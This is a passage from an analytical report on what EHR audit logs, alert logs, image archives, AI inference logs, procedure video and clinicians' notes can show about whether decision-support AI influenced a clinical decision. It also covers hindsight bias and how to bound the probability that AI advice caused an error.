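Decision-support AI can leave traces in the EHR audit log, alert logs, the image archive, the AI system's inference log and recordings of procedures. These records often show that the software produced an output, and sometimes that the output appeared on a screen, but none can confirm that a clinician looked at it or was influenced by it.

### The EHR audit log

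Hospitals originally kept audit logs for security, according to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2022). An entry includes the user, action, time and patient, and may also include the user's role, the workstation and the part of the record they opened.

*Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of an emergency physician who opens a scan result at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The log records this as a single row, whose meaning depends on the rows around it, such as those showing who had already opened the chart. The paper suggests that the row can mark a shift in the physician's attention. That is a reasonable assumption for studying how teams work, but the row shows only that the result was open, and the physician could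 have been called away before reading it.

In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers timed 101 patient visits and compared their notes with the audit log to test whether its times were accurate. Physicians' logged and observed login times were close on average, but the standard deviation of the difference was more than seven times the mean difference. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out across visits, so the close average doesn't show that the time logged for a single visit is accurate.

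Logs are less reliable for measuring how long something took than for showing when it happened. Huilgol and colleagues note that a log can overestimate how long a physician used the record if they left it open and walked away, or underestimate it if they had several windows open at once. Many researchers therefore try to count only active use. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of such research, found that only 34 of 58 articles that measured active use explained how they defined it. One common method, from the EHR supplier Epic, uses a five-second threshold for inactivity, so a doctor who spent 20 seconds reading a warning without touching the mouse could appear inactive for most of that time.

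### What doctors did after opening an alert

An alert log typically lists the alert, the patient, the recipient, the time and any response. Some systems also ask clinicians why they are dismissing an alert. The answer is some evidence of their reasoning, but a clinician in a hurry may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest.

Alerts that do not interrupt are harder to trace, because they wait in an inbox and a doctor may act on them much later. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (Amroze, Field and colleagues, 2019) traced 799 of these alerts, sent to 75 primary care physicians at a Massachusetts medical group in 2010 and 2011. The alerts concerned the medications of older patients who had just left hospital. Simple rules generated them, so the study is evidence about logs rather than AI.

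The physicians opened 627 of the alerts, and other staff opened the remaining 172. The researchers could follow what the physician did next for 616 alerts. In 208 cases (34%), the physician looked at the patient's record within five minutes. In the other 408, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds.

| Type of alert | Physician looked at the patient's record within five minutes | Physician viewed or ordered medications by the end of the next day | Physician viewed or ordered laboratory tests by the end of the next day |
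|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 125 of 445 (28%) | 95 of 593 (16%) | 100 of 593 (17%) |
| Recommendation about medication | 17 of 31 (55%) | 18 of 37 (49%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Recommendation to order a test | 66 of 140 (47%) | 41 of 169 (24%) | 60 of 169 (36%) |

Physicians were more likely to act after an alert that made a recommendation, which suggests the wording mattered. But they viewed or ordered laboratory tests more often after a recommendation about medication than after one to order a test. They may have checked test results before changing a dose. It is also possible that patients whose medication needed changing were sicker and would have received more attention anyway. With only 37 alerts of this type, chance may have contributed too.

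In 538 of the 799 cases, the physician had done something in the patient's record by the end of the day after someone opened the alert. The alerts may not have prompted all of this activity, because physicians often review the records of patients who have just left hospital. The log analysis had no comparison group without alerts, but the original randomised trial of the alerts did, and it found that they neither increased office visits nor reduced hospital readmissions.

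The 261 alerts with no recorded follow-up are just as ambiguous. A physician who read the alert and correctly decided that no action was needed would leave the same trace as one who closed it unread. The physician might also have acted outside the EHR, for example by calling the patient.

The logs were also hard to interpret. Amroze and colleagues had no clear guide to the codes, so a physician performed actions in simulated patients' records while a data manager checked which log entries appeared. They recommend planning this work before a study begins, partly because some hospitals keep log data for only a limited time.

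### Counting how often a score appeared

The New York hospitals that introduced the COVID-19 score tracked its use by counting displays. From 16 May to 5 June 2020, the score appeared in 1,122 patient lists, and clinicians opened 3,374 reports on individual patients that contained it. The number of list displays rose over time, which Razavian and colleagues took as a sign that clinicians were adopting the score.

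Each time a list was opened, it counted as one display, however many patients were on it. The totals do not show how many scores appeared, whose scores they were or whether anyone read them. A doctor who added the score column to their list would add to the count every time they opened the list, even if they had stopped paying attention to the score. Neither count measured how often clinicians hovered over a score to see what had contributed to it, which would have been better evidence of interest.

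Clinicians probably never saw most of the scores. The software made about 11,000 predictions a day during the ten days of live testing. The display counts, which cover a slightly different period, average about 53 lists and 161 reports a day. If each list had included 20 patients with scores, about 1,230 scores a day would have appeared on a screen, or roughly one for every nine predictions. An investigator who found a score in the software's own records could not assume that it had appeared on a doctor's screen.

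### AI marks in the image archive

Radiologists usually view images in a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores them and may log who opened them. AI results can reach the PACS in several forms. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft, accepts "secondary captures", which are images with the AI's marks permanently drawn on them. The draft prefers formats that store the marks and findings as separate data that the viewer can show or hide.

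The Royal College of Radiologists favours marks that can be hidden, partly because trainees can form their own opinion first. An investigator reconstructing a decision later can see from a secondary capture how the marks looked, but the radiologist may not have opened that image. A separate layer preserves the marks too, but it does not show whether they were switched on, so the investigator also needs a log of when the radiologist showed or hid them.

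Some software may leave no marks in the image archive (PACS). If the viewing software draws the overlay when the radiologist opens the image and does not save it, the PACS will contain only the original image. *To buy or not to buy*, a 2021 guide to commercial AI for radiology, advises hospitals to ask whether a product saves its results or recomputes them each time. According to *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* (2024), most common detection tools show their findings in a separate window, outside the reporting workflow. The PACS may then have no record that the radiologist opened that window.

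There appears to be no published figure for how often hospitals store AI results with the images, but indirect evidence suggests that practice varies. In 2022, *Interactive Multimedia Reporting Technical Considerations*, a white paper by two informatics societies, reported that AI output came in various proprietary, non-standard formats. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a review from September 2026, reports that not all PACS viewers support the standard formats, and that some systems still use proprietary overlays or secondary captures. A hospital that replaces its viewer could therefore keep an AI result but be unable to display it.

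The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* leaves the retention of AI results to each practice's own policy, but advises against storing AI output permanently unless a clinician has incorporated it into the reporting process. This presumably prevents other doctors from mistaking an unchecked finding for a confirmed one. But if a hospital took it to mean keeping only the findings that radiologists accept, the archive would be misleading. If the AI marked 100 possible nodules and radiologists accepted 70, the archive would contain only the 70 accepted marks, with no trace of any cancer that the AI marked and a radiologist wrongly dismissed.

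Software that reorders the reading queue may leave another kind of trace. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes a system in Utrecht that can send the PACS a value for sorting each scan in the queue and a short explanation of that value. The explanation would help someone investigate why a scan moved up the queue, but not why a scan was pushed back when others moved ahead of it.

### Inference logs and video

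The hospital, the AI vendor or the company that runs the AI platform may hold the inference log. In *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (2024), the software that managed the AI added every result to a database and logged file transfers and processing times.

These logs can reveal problems that clinicians cannot see. At the Bern hospital, Noori and colleagues found that BEACON's predicted risk fell as the patient's last laboratory test became older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor looking at a low score could not have known that it was low partly because nobody had ordered a test recently.

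An inference log can include alerts that no clinician saw, as in the Nairobi trial. It may also lack the image that the AI analysed. The Royal College of Radiologists says that platforms hold images temporarily and then delete them, so an investigator would have to match the log entry to the original image in the PACS.

Procedure video contains more of what the clinician could see than any of the other records. It can show whether a polyp was in view, for how long, and whether the endoscopist moved closer. It also shows the AI's boxes if the recorder was connected after the AI system, rather than before it. Running the software again on a recording without boxes might reproduce them, but only with the same version and settings. Neither kind of recording shows where the endoscopist was looking.

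No single retention period applies to these records. The table shows which steps between output and decision each one can establish.

| Record | What an entry contains | Who holds it and for how long | Produced? | Displayed? | Looked at? | Changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHR audit log | User, action, time, patient and part of the record | Hospital, under local storage policy | Only if the output is in the EHR | Sometimes | No | No |
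| Alert log | Alert, patient, recipient, time and any response | Usually the hospital, under local storage policy | Yes | Yes, if it logs opening or acknowledgement | No, though a response makes it likely | No |
| PACS | Images, any saved AI results and sometimes who opened them | Hospital, with AI results under local policy | If it saves the result | Sometimes | No | No |
| Inference log | Input, model version, output and time | Hospital, vendor or platform company, for a period that varies | Yes | No | No | No |
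| Procedure video | The camera's view, with or without the overlay | Hospital, if it records and keeps the video | If the recording includes the overlay | If the recording includes the overlay | No | No |

### A log for the invented case

In the invented case of the woman with a cough, the software drew a box round a nodule in her right lung, and the radiologist missed a small collapsed lung on the left. A hospital with unusually good logs might have these entries:

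| Source | Time on its own clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inference log | 09:02:11 | Chest radiograph received, nodule model version 3.2 |
| Inference log | 09:02:49 | One box, right lung, score 78, result sent to PACS |
| PACS | 09:02:10 | AI result received and saved |
| PACS | 09:02:31 | Radiologist opens image, AI marks switched on |
| PACS | 09:03:40 | Radiologist closes image |
| EHR audit log | 09:04:20 | Radiologist signs report |

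By the PACS clock, the AI's result arrived 21 seconds before the radiologist opened the radiograph. The PACS recorded that arrival 39 seconds before the AI system recorded sending the result, which is impossible, so the PACS clock must be at least 39 seconds behind the AI system's. Without the arrival entry, an investigator comparing the AI system's time with the opening of the image would have concluded that the radiologist had 18 seconds to look at it before the box was ready, and could have mistaken a concurrent reading for one that began without AI.

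The entries indicate that version 3.2 produced the box and that it was on the screen from the start. They also show that the image was open for 69 seconds, but not how much of that time the radiologist spent looking at it or which lung the radiologist looked at first. The entries contain nothing about the collapsed lung because the software did not check for it.

An investigator who did not know this might wrongly assume that the software had checked the left lung and found it clear. The Royal College of Radiologists wants AI platforms to send a list of the abnormalities the software assessed and its accuracy for each. Saving that list with the image would prevent this mistake, but it would not show whether the radiologist had made the same mistake when reading the radiograph.

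### Results that change after the decision

A later run can replace the output a clinician saw. The New York software recalculated each patient's score every 30 minutes. Suppose a doctor sends a patient home at 10:00, when the score is a green 15, and new blood results raise it to an orange 25 at 10:30. If the hospital keeps only the latest score, the doctor will appear to have ignored a warning.

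EHR logs do not necessarily keep earlier versions of lists that change over time, such as a patient's medications or a physician's inbox. Amroze and colleagues found that theirs did not. To work out how many messages a physician had when an alert arrived, they had to collect a year of earlier messages and remove those the physician had already dealt with.

Software updates can cause a similar problem. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that a new version can change how well an algorithm performs. A hospital that did not save the original result may get a different one if it runs the new version on the old image. The American College of Radiology asks manufacturers to tell customers before a new version is installed, and asks practices to record the version and deployment date of each model. These records would usually be enough to identify which version produced a result, unless the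 update took place partway through the day. Other changes may not appear in the version number. During the Nairobi trial, the clinics revised the instructions they gave to GPT-4o, so the same model could have responded differently to the same notes.

### AI outside hospital systems

When a doctor describes a patient to a general chatbot on their own phone, the hospital has no record of the conversation. The chatbot company may keep it, but it would be difficult to connect to the patient if the doctor left out the name. The EHR audit log might show the doctor opening a test result, closing it and ordering a drug ten minutes later, but not that they asked for advice in between.

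It is unclear how common this is. Noori and colleagues cite a finding that 48% of clinicians across 109 countries use AI in their work, but this includes tools that their employers provide. *4 in 5 RSNA Radiologists Say Their Organizations Quietly Use "Shadow AI"*, a press release by the market research firm Black Book, reports a November 2025 poll of 208 radiologists about AI used outside formal governance. The headline figure is weak evidence because the poll used a convenience sample, and Black Book describes the results as directional. The figure is also about organisations rather than individual decisions, so it doesn't show how many patients' care the tools affected.

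This gap affects comparisons as well as individual cases. If some clinicians in a group without decision support consult a chatbot, their decisions are not unaided. A study that treats those decisions as D(0), the decision without AI, may underestimate the influence of the hospital's own software.

### Would a complete log solve the problem?

A hospital would solve many of the problems above if it recorded every AI output, every version and every second that each result was on a screen, all on one clock. These records could clear a doctor accused of ignoring a warning that never appeared. They could also rule out direct influence from a particular output, although the software might still have affected the patient by changing the doctor's habits or the order of the queue.

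The log would still not distinguish between two radiologists who opened the same image with the same box and signed the same report, even if only one of them had spotted the nodule before noticing the box. Adding eye tracking would help only partly. The experiment by Taib and colleagues suggests that AI can change a radiologist's judgement without changing their gaze much.

Larger collections of logs may reveal patterns that a single case cannot show. Eberhard and colleagues propose training a general AI model on audit logs, and they cite earlier work that used such data to predict which patients would go home the next day and which physicians were burnt out. But a model that accurately predicts what clinicians do with AI does not show what they would have done without it. Researchers also need comparable cases in which the output did not appear. Detailed logs can help identify them, as in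 Nairobi, where the background runs found visits in which an alert would have appeared.

More detailed logs could also change how clinicians behave. Eberhard and colleagues consider it high-risk to use audit logs to discipline individuals or score their productivity, and say that such uses need separate justification and oversight. If a hospital penalised doctors for leaving alerts unopened, some might open every alert without reading it. The log would then record more opened alerts, but each would be weaker evidence that anyone had read it.

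## What notes and recollection preserve

Only clinicians can report what they thought of an AI output, and the obvious place to do so is the patient's notes. Professional bodies ask clinicians to record only part of this, and a clinician's account of what influenced them may be wrong. It becomes even less reliable once the clinician knows the patient's outcome.

### What a note is for

Clinicians write notes mainly so that colleagues know what they found and what should happen next. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) asks for a short conclusion that answers the referring doctor's question and recommends specific actions. It discourages lists of irrelevant negative findings, which weaken a report and can lead to unnecessary tests. A family doctor who reads that a patient has a lung nodule needs to know when to arrange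 the next scan, and may see no use in knowing that software drew a box round it.

Mentioning the AI would not reduce the radiologist's responsibility either. The Royal College of Radiologists says in its draft on AI workflows that radiologists remain medicolegally responsible for interpreting the image whether or not they used AI.

When a radiologist agrees with an AI mark, the finding is already in the report. A rejected mark is even less likely to leave a trace, because a radiologist who dismisses it as a blood vessel usually has no finding to report. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often reports mention AI, and such a count would be hard to interpret because a template can add the same sentence about AI to every report.

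### What professional bodies ask for

The 2025 standards require radiologists to identify AI-generated content in a report, and a named human author to review and approve it. This rule clearly covers a paragraph drafted by a language model, but it is less clear whether it covers a nodule that a radiologist describes in their own words after seeing the AI's box around it. In the invented case of the woman with a cough, the radiologist could reasonably have thought the rule did not apply.

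The standards also warn against using structured or AI-generated formats to imply scrutiny that did not happen. An automatically inserted line such as "AI result reviewed" could do this.

The American College of Radiology comes closer to asking for a record of AI's influence. In guidance its council approved in 2026, it tells practices to consider whether radiologists should report the AI output and any agreement or disagreement with it. It adds that some US states may require radiologists to report the output, but otherwise leaves the choice to each practice.

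Ordinary reports could occasionally preserve the radiologist's opinion from both before and after the AI result. The British draft says AI analysis should finish before the radiologist starts reading, but in the rare cases where the report comes first, the radiologist may look again and amend it. Under the 2025 standards, hospitals should keep formal version control of any change made after someone else has opened the report. The two versions would show what the radiologist changed after seeing the AI result, though a second look alone might have prompted the same change.

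### Can people say what swayed them?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives a classic reason to doubt people's accounts of why they chose something. In one experiment, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

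Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. Such an explanation is right only when the real cause is also plausible. By this reasoning, a radiologist who believes that experts are not easily swayed might sincerely deny that a box drawn by the software had affected them. Another might credit the software with a finding they would have made anyway.

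In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they didn't make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their choice with details found only in the face they had rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness.

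Several objections limit what these experiments imply about doctors. *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (Smith and Miller, 1978) pointed out that many of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson relied on compared groups, so a participant who had seen only one version could not know that the other produced different choices. The same is true of a radiologist who sees a case only with the AI output. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argued that people can report accurately on what they were attending to, especially during a task or immediately afterwards.

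Careful questioning may also help. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces, but had an interviewer help participants describe some of their choices in detail. Participants detected 80% of the swaps involving those choices.

Choosing between faces or identical stockings also requires no training, whereas a radiologist judging a nodule can point to its size, its edges and an earlier scan. A box on the image is also far more conspicuous than the position of a pair of stockings. Radiologists may therefore report fairly accurately that a box drew their attention to something. They seem less likely to notice that a low score made them slightly more willing to dismiss a shadow. Their expertise could even make a mistaken explanation more convincing, because they can always find a respectable clinical reason for their decision.

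### What doctors say and what they do

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, compared doctors' opinions of AI with their prescriptions. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients described on a computer. For some patients, the doctors saw an AI recommendation, with or without an explanation. The recommendation shifted the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour without an explanation and by 85 ml an hour with one, compared with the doses doctors chose for the same patients without advice.

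Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful the explanations had been. Their ratings did not correlate with how closely their doses had matched the AI's recommendations, so the researchers doubted the value of self-reports.

This is weaker evidence against self-reports than it may seem. A doctor might find an explanation useful because it gave them a reason to reject the advice. Adding an explanation also made little difference to the doses, so there was little effect for the ratings to reflect. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated the explanations 2.22 on average and consultants rated them 1.97, so many may have been right that the explanations did little for them.

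In the later eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians rated one type of explanation, a set of similar past cases, 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness on average. Yet they looked at it about six times as much as its size would predict, a higher ratio than for any other explanation. They may have relied on it more than they realised, or looked at it for so long because it was confusing.

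Rating an AI as useful is also different from saying that it influenced a decision. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* reports an experiment in which physicians addressed influence more directly, by rating how strongly they agreed that the AI result had contributed to their final decision. Those with more prior exposure to AI agreed more strongly. The AI may have influenced them more, or they may have been more comfortable admitting its influence.

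In an intensive care simulation described in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. To test whether doctors know how much AI has swayed them, a study would need to compare measured changes like these with what they said about the same decisions.

### The Periop ORACLE trial

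The Periop ORACLE trial, at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, collected much of what such a comparison would need. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes how anaesthesia clinicians in a remote monitoring room reviewed patients' records during surgery. The clinicians rated each patient's risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury within seven days, on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

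In a randomly chosen half of the reviews, the clinicians also opened a display of machine learning predictions. It showed the probability of each complication and the factors that contributed most to that probability. On the review form, the researchers asked whether the clinician had looked at the display before making their own predictions, whether it agreed with their previous opinion, and whether it had changed that opinion.

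The results come from *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) and cover 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. The table gives agreement as weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death | 0.62 | 0.75 |
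| Agreement with the model on kidney injury | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| AUC of clinicians' predictions of death | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| AUC of clinicians' predictions of kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 |

The display clearly moved clinicians' predictions towards the model's, but the gains in accuracy for death and kidney injury were not statistically significant. The trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit, because the 95% confidence intervals for the difference in AUC reached 0.097 for death and 0.091 for kidney injury, above the 0.07 that Fritz and colleagues had set as the smallest difference that would matter clinically.

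These results compare predictions, so they do not show whether the clinicians knew that the display had influenced them. The questions on the form could not show this for any single patient either, because clinicians saw the display before they wrote down a prediction, and the "previous opinion" in the question existed only in their memory. A clinician who had been inclined to choose "average risk" might see a high probability and then sincerely remember having been worried all along.

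Across many patients, however, researchers could partly check clinicians' answers about whether the display changed their opinion. Suppose the display is shown in a random selection of reviews, and clinicians' ratings match the model's in 75% of reviews with it and 60% without it. The display must then have changed the rating in at least 15% of the reviews that included it. If clinicians reported a change of opinion in only 5% of those reviews, they failed to report one in at least 10%, though the researchers couldn't tell which.

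### How outcomes change the memory of a decision

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. Arkes and colleagues (1981), in *Hindsight Bias Among Physicians Weighing the Likelihood of Diagnoses*, gave 75 physicians the same case history and four possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer. The researchers told the rest that one of the diagnoses was correct and asked what probabilities they would have given beforehand. Physicians who were told that one of the least likely diagnoses was correct gave it a much higher probability than the first group did.

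Knowing the outcome also changes how reviewers judge a colleague's care. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, with identical care but a different outcome. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one, it rose by 28 points. Strictly, this is outcome bias, because the reviewers were judging the quality of the care rather than how predictable the injury was.

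Neither experiment involved AI, but AI warnings seem likely to produce the same effects. Software might mark 200 harmless shadows and 10 cancers in a month, all with similar scores, so each mark would have about a 5% chance of being a cancer. If a radiologist dismisses a mark that turns out to be cancer, a reviewer will see the correct warning that the radiologist ignored, but not the 200 false alarms. The radiologist may also remember the mark as more worrying than it seemed at the time.

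A note written before anyone knows the outcome is protected from hindsight bias. If the radiologist writes "AI mark in right lung, probably a vessel, low suspicion", later events cannot change the recorded assessment. But if the radiologist was mistaken about their own reasoning when they wrote the note, the note will contain that mistake.

### How much AI material belongs in the note

Lawyers who advise hospitals tend to favour short notes. In a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, its lawyer James Flynn warns that keeping too many of the prompts, confidence scores and alternative suggestions that AI systems generate creates litigation risk, and that "excess AI artifacts muddy" the narrative in the clinical note. His colleague Alaap Shah recommends that the medical record contain content a clinician has reviewed, that a retention policy cover drafts and advice, and that system logs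 and confidence scores be kept in separate governance files.

Hindsight bias helps explain the concern about litigation. After a patient has been harmed, a discarded suggestion that nobody thought important at the time could look like an ignored warning. But a patient trying to find out what went wrong might want the very material a hospital's lawyer would rather not keep. Shah's separate files would partly meet both needs if the hospital kept them long enough and could match them to the patient.

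Under Flynn's test, an AI output belongs in the record if it materially informed or documented a clinical decision. To apply the first part of the test, someone has to know whether the output influenced the clinician. If that judgement rests on the clinician's own impression, the record will leave out the outputs that influenced them without their noticing.

Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a South African trade article from an insurance perspective, says that notes must explain why the clinician agreed or disagreed with the software. Draft monitoring guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists gives hospitals another reason to record disagreement, because it recommends tracking how often AI and humans disagree as part of checking whether staff rely on the software too much or disregard it.

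Recording agreement can also help the next doctor. A doctor who sees a nodule in both the AI result and the radiologist's report may take them for two independent opinions. A short note that the radiologist saw the AI's box first would prevent this mistake, without requiring the radiologist to judge how much the box had influenced them.

If a hospital asks for an explanation only when clinicians disagree with the AI, agreeing is quicker, which could encourage automation bias in a busy clinic. A report with no comment would also be ambiguous, because the radiologist might have agreed with the AI, overlooked its output or never received it. Asking for the same brief entry in every case would avoid both problems, but clinicians who fill it in dozens of times a day may start doing so without thinking.

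## Working out afterwards what difference the system made

After a mistake, an investigator can often find out which AI output was on the clinician's screen, but cannot observe what the clinician would have done without it. Experiments can put limits on the probability that the output caused the mistake, and hospitals can measure the system's average influence across many patients. Reports of incidents involving AI devices often lack basic facts, such as when and where they happened.

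### Reviewing the missed collapsed lung

Suppose the woman in the invented case returns the next day, short of breath, and a new radiograph shows that her left lung has collapsed further. A radiologist looks back at the first image and sees that the collapse was already visible. The hospital opens a review, using the unusually good logs described earlier.

The reviewers first identify the software from the inference log, which lists version 3.2 of the nodule model, and retrieve the radiograph it analysed from the PACS, the hospital's image archive. They also need the settings, because the same version could draw a box at a score of 50 in one hospital and only above 80 in another.

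The reviewers then run version 3.2 on the radiograph again. If it draws one box with a score of 78, as in the log, they can be fairly confident they have the right version, settings and image. A different score would mean something had changed, perhaps in the software that prepares the image for the model. If the vendor has withdrawn version 3.2 and kept no copy, they cannot do this check.

Re-running a case can also help explain an output if the system logged enough detail. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a diagnostic system that logs each question put to its model, the patient information available at that point and the probability of each possible answer. A reviewer can remove a test result and run the case again in seconds. When the researchers left out two blood tests, lipase and amylase, the system's accuracy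 in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. In four cases where the system was confident but wrong, they traced each decision to one imaging report. This method explains the software's output but not how a clinician interpreted it.

Next, the reviewers put the events in order. After allowing for the slow PACS clock, they can confirm that the box was already on the image when the radiologist opened it. They cannot tell whether the radiologist closed the image before signing the report, because they do not know how the EHR's clock compares with the others.

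The reviewers have no record of whether the radiologist found the nodule before noticing the box, whether they searched the left lung, or whether they saw the collapse and dismissed it.

The reviewers could ask the radiologist what they would have reported without the box, but the radiologist now knows the outcome and may never have known what influenced them. Showing them the image again without the box has the same problem. The reviewers would do better to mix the image, without the box, into a set of ordinary radiographs and ask other radiologists to read them. If nearly all of them report the collapse, the original miss was unusual, but if few do, the first radiologist might well have missed it anyway.

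The reviewers also know the outcome, which could bias their judgement of the radiologist's care. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, offer a way to reduce this bias, although they audited AI systems rather than clinicians. They replayed 300 cases in stages and gave each system only the evidence available at that stage. If the timing of an event was unclear, they revealed it on the latest plausible day, so that any mistake would withhold information rather than reveal it too early. They gave the final diagnosis to the AI judge that rated the decisions, but instructed it to accept any defensible alternative and not to penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it.

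In one hospital's cases, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. A hospital that reviews only cases with bad outcomes could overlook similar decisions by its clinicians.

### Limits on the probability of causation

The probability of causation is the probability that an outcome which followed an exposure would not have occurred without it. Here the exposure is wrong advice from software, and the outcome is an error by the clinician. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains why even a very large randomised trial can usually only place this probability within a range. A trial can measure the error rate with and without wrong advice, but it cannot show how many of the errors made with the advice would have happened anyway, because no clinician makes the same decision both with and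 without it.

Suppose clinicians make errors in 30% of cases with wrong advice and 10% without it. Among 100 similar cases, all, some or none of the 10 errors expected without the advice could also be among the 30 expected with it.

| What the clinician would do | Complete overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Make an error with or without the advice | 10 | 0 |
| Make an error only with the advice | 20 | 30 |
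| Make an error only without the advice | 0 | 10 |
| Make no error either way | 70 | 60 |

Both columns fit the trial's results. With complete overlap, the advice caused 20 of the 30 errors, or 67%. With no overlap, it caused all 30. In general, when p1 is at least as high as p0:

(p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

If p1 is lower than p0, the lower limit is zero. In this example, the probability can be above 67% only if the wrong advice sometimes prevents an error, perhaps because an implausible box makes the radiologist look more carefully. If the reviewers could rule this out, the probability would be exactly 67%.

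The upper limit on the probability that the AI caused an error falls below 100% only when errors are common. In the experiment on brain scans described earlier, the least experienced readers failed to rate the falsely marked scans as unremarkable 36.7% of the time without AI and 76.7% of the time with it. The marks could have caused errors only on scans the readers would have rated correctly without AI, which were 63.3% of the total. The probability that a false mark caused any one of their errors with AI was therefore between 52% and 83%.

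The lower limit passes 50% when p1 is more than twice p0. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) notes that people often treat this as enough to establish responsibility in a civil court, where the standard is the balance of probabilities. In the breast screening experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers missed a median of 29% of cancers without AI and 61% when the AI had missed them too. This gives a lower limit of 52%, but it would have been 49% if the readers had missed 31% without AI. With only ten readers and 14 cancers, the experiment is too small to show whether the true limit is above 50%.

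A smaller increase in errors does not show that the advice was probably harmless. If the error rate is 15% with the advice and 10% without it, the probability that the advice caused a given error is at least 33% and could be as high as 100%.

The limits also depend on how often clinicians make errors without the advice, and studies that report only a change in accuracy leave this out. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The lower limit would be 53% if clinicians would otherwise have been wrong in 10% of cases, and 27% if they would have been wrong in 30%.

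### Applying group results to one clinician

These limits assume that clinicians who received wrong advice would otherwise have made errors as often as those who did not receive it. This is likely when advice is assigned at random, but it may not hold in routine hospital data. If radiologists switch the AI on mainly for difficult images, they will make more errors with it than without it, even if it has no effect.

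That argument can also be used against evidence from a clinical trial. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) describes an imaginary lawsuit over a man who died after taking a drug. The manufacturer cites a trial in which the drug barely raised the death rate. The plaintiff replies that people in the trial took the drug because the researchers told them to, whereas the man who died had chosen to take it.

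Combining a trial with routine data can sometimes show whether the AI caused an error. Suppose a trial shows that radiologists would misread 10% of all images if they never used AI. In routine work they choose when to switch it on, and the images they misread with it off make up 10% of all images. Those are all the images they would misread unaided, so the AI must have caused any error they made with it on. Dawid and colleagues give an example with the same logic, but real data are unlikely to produce such a clear result.

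The clinician and the case must also resemble those in the experiment. The most experienced readers of the brain scans made errors on 36.7% of the falsely marked scans both with and without AI, so for them the limits are 0% and 100%. The answer for a particular doctor therefore depends heavily on which group they belong to. A lawyer could argue for a comparison with doctors in the same specialty at the end of a long shift, but a group that specific may be too small to give a reliable error rate. A court might also doubt results from an experiment in which half the patients had cancer, the researchers had planted the wrong advice and readers' mistakes could not harm anyone.

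Even with a perfect match, the reviewers would still need to decide what "without the output" means before they calculate anything. In the invented case, it could mean a hospital with no AI, or one where the software ran and drew no box. A radiologist who saw no box might have taken the whole image to be normal and missed the collapse for a different reason.

An error can also have several causes. The box, a long shift and the faintness of the collapse might each have been necessary for the miss, in which case removing any one would have prevented it. Dawid and colleagues point out that the probabilities for different causes can therefore add up to more than 100%. A high probability that the box caused the miss would not rule out the long shift as another cause.

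The experiments on wrong advice don't match the invented case well because the box was correct. The relevant error rates are the rates at which radiologists miss the collapsed lung with and without a box round the nodule. Suppose the hospital asks 40 radiologists to read the image, half with the box and half without. If 12 of the 20 with the box and 8 of the 20 without it miss the collapse, the limits are 33% and 100%. The 20-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

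### Withholding the output at random

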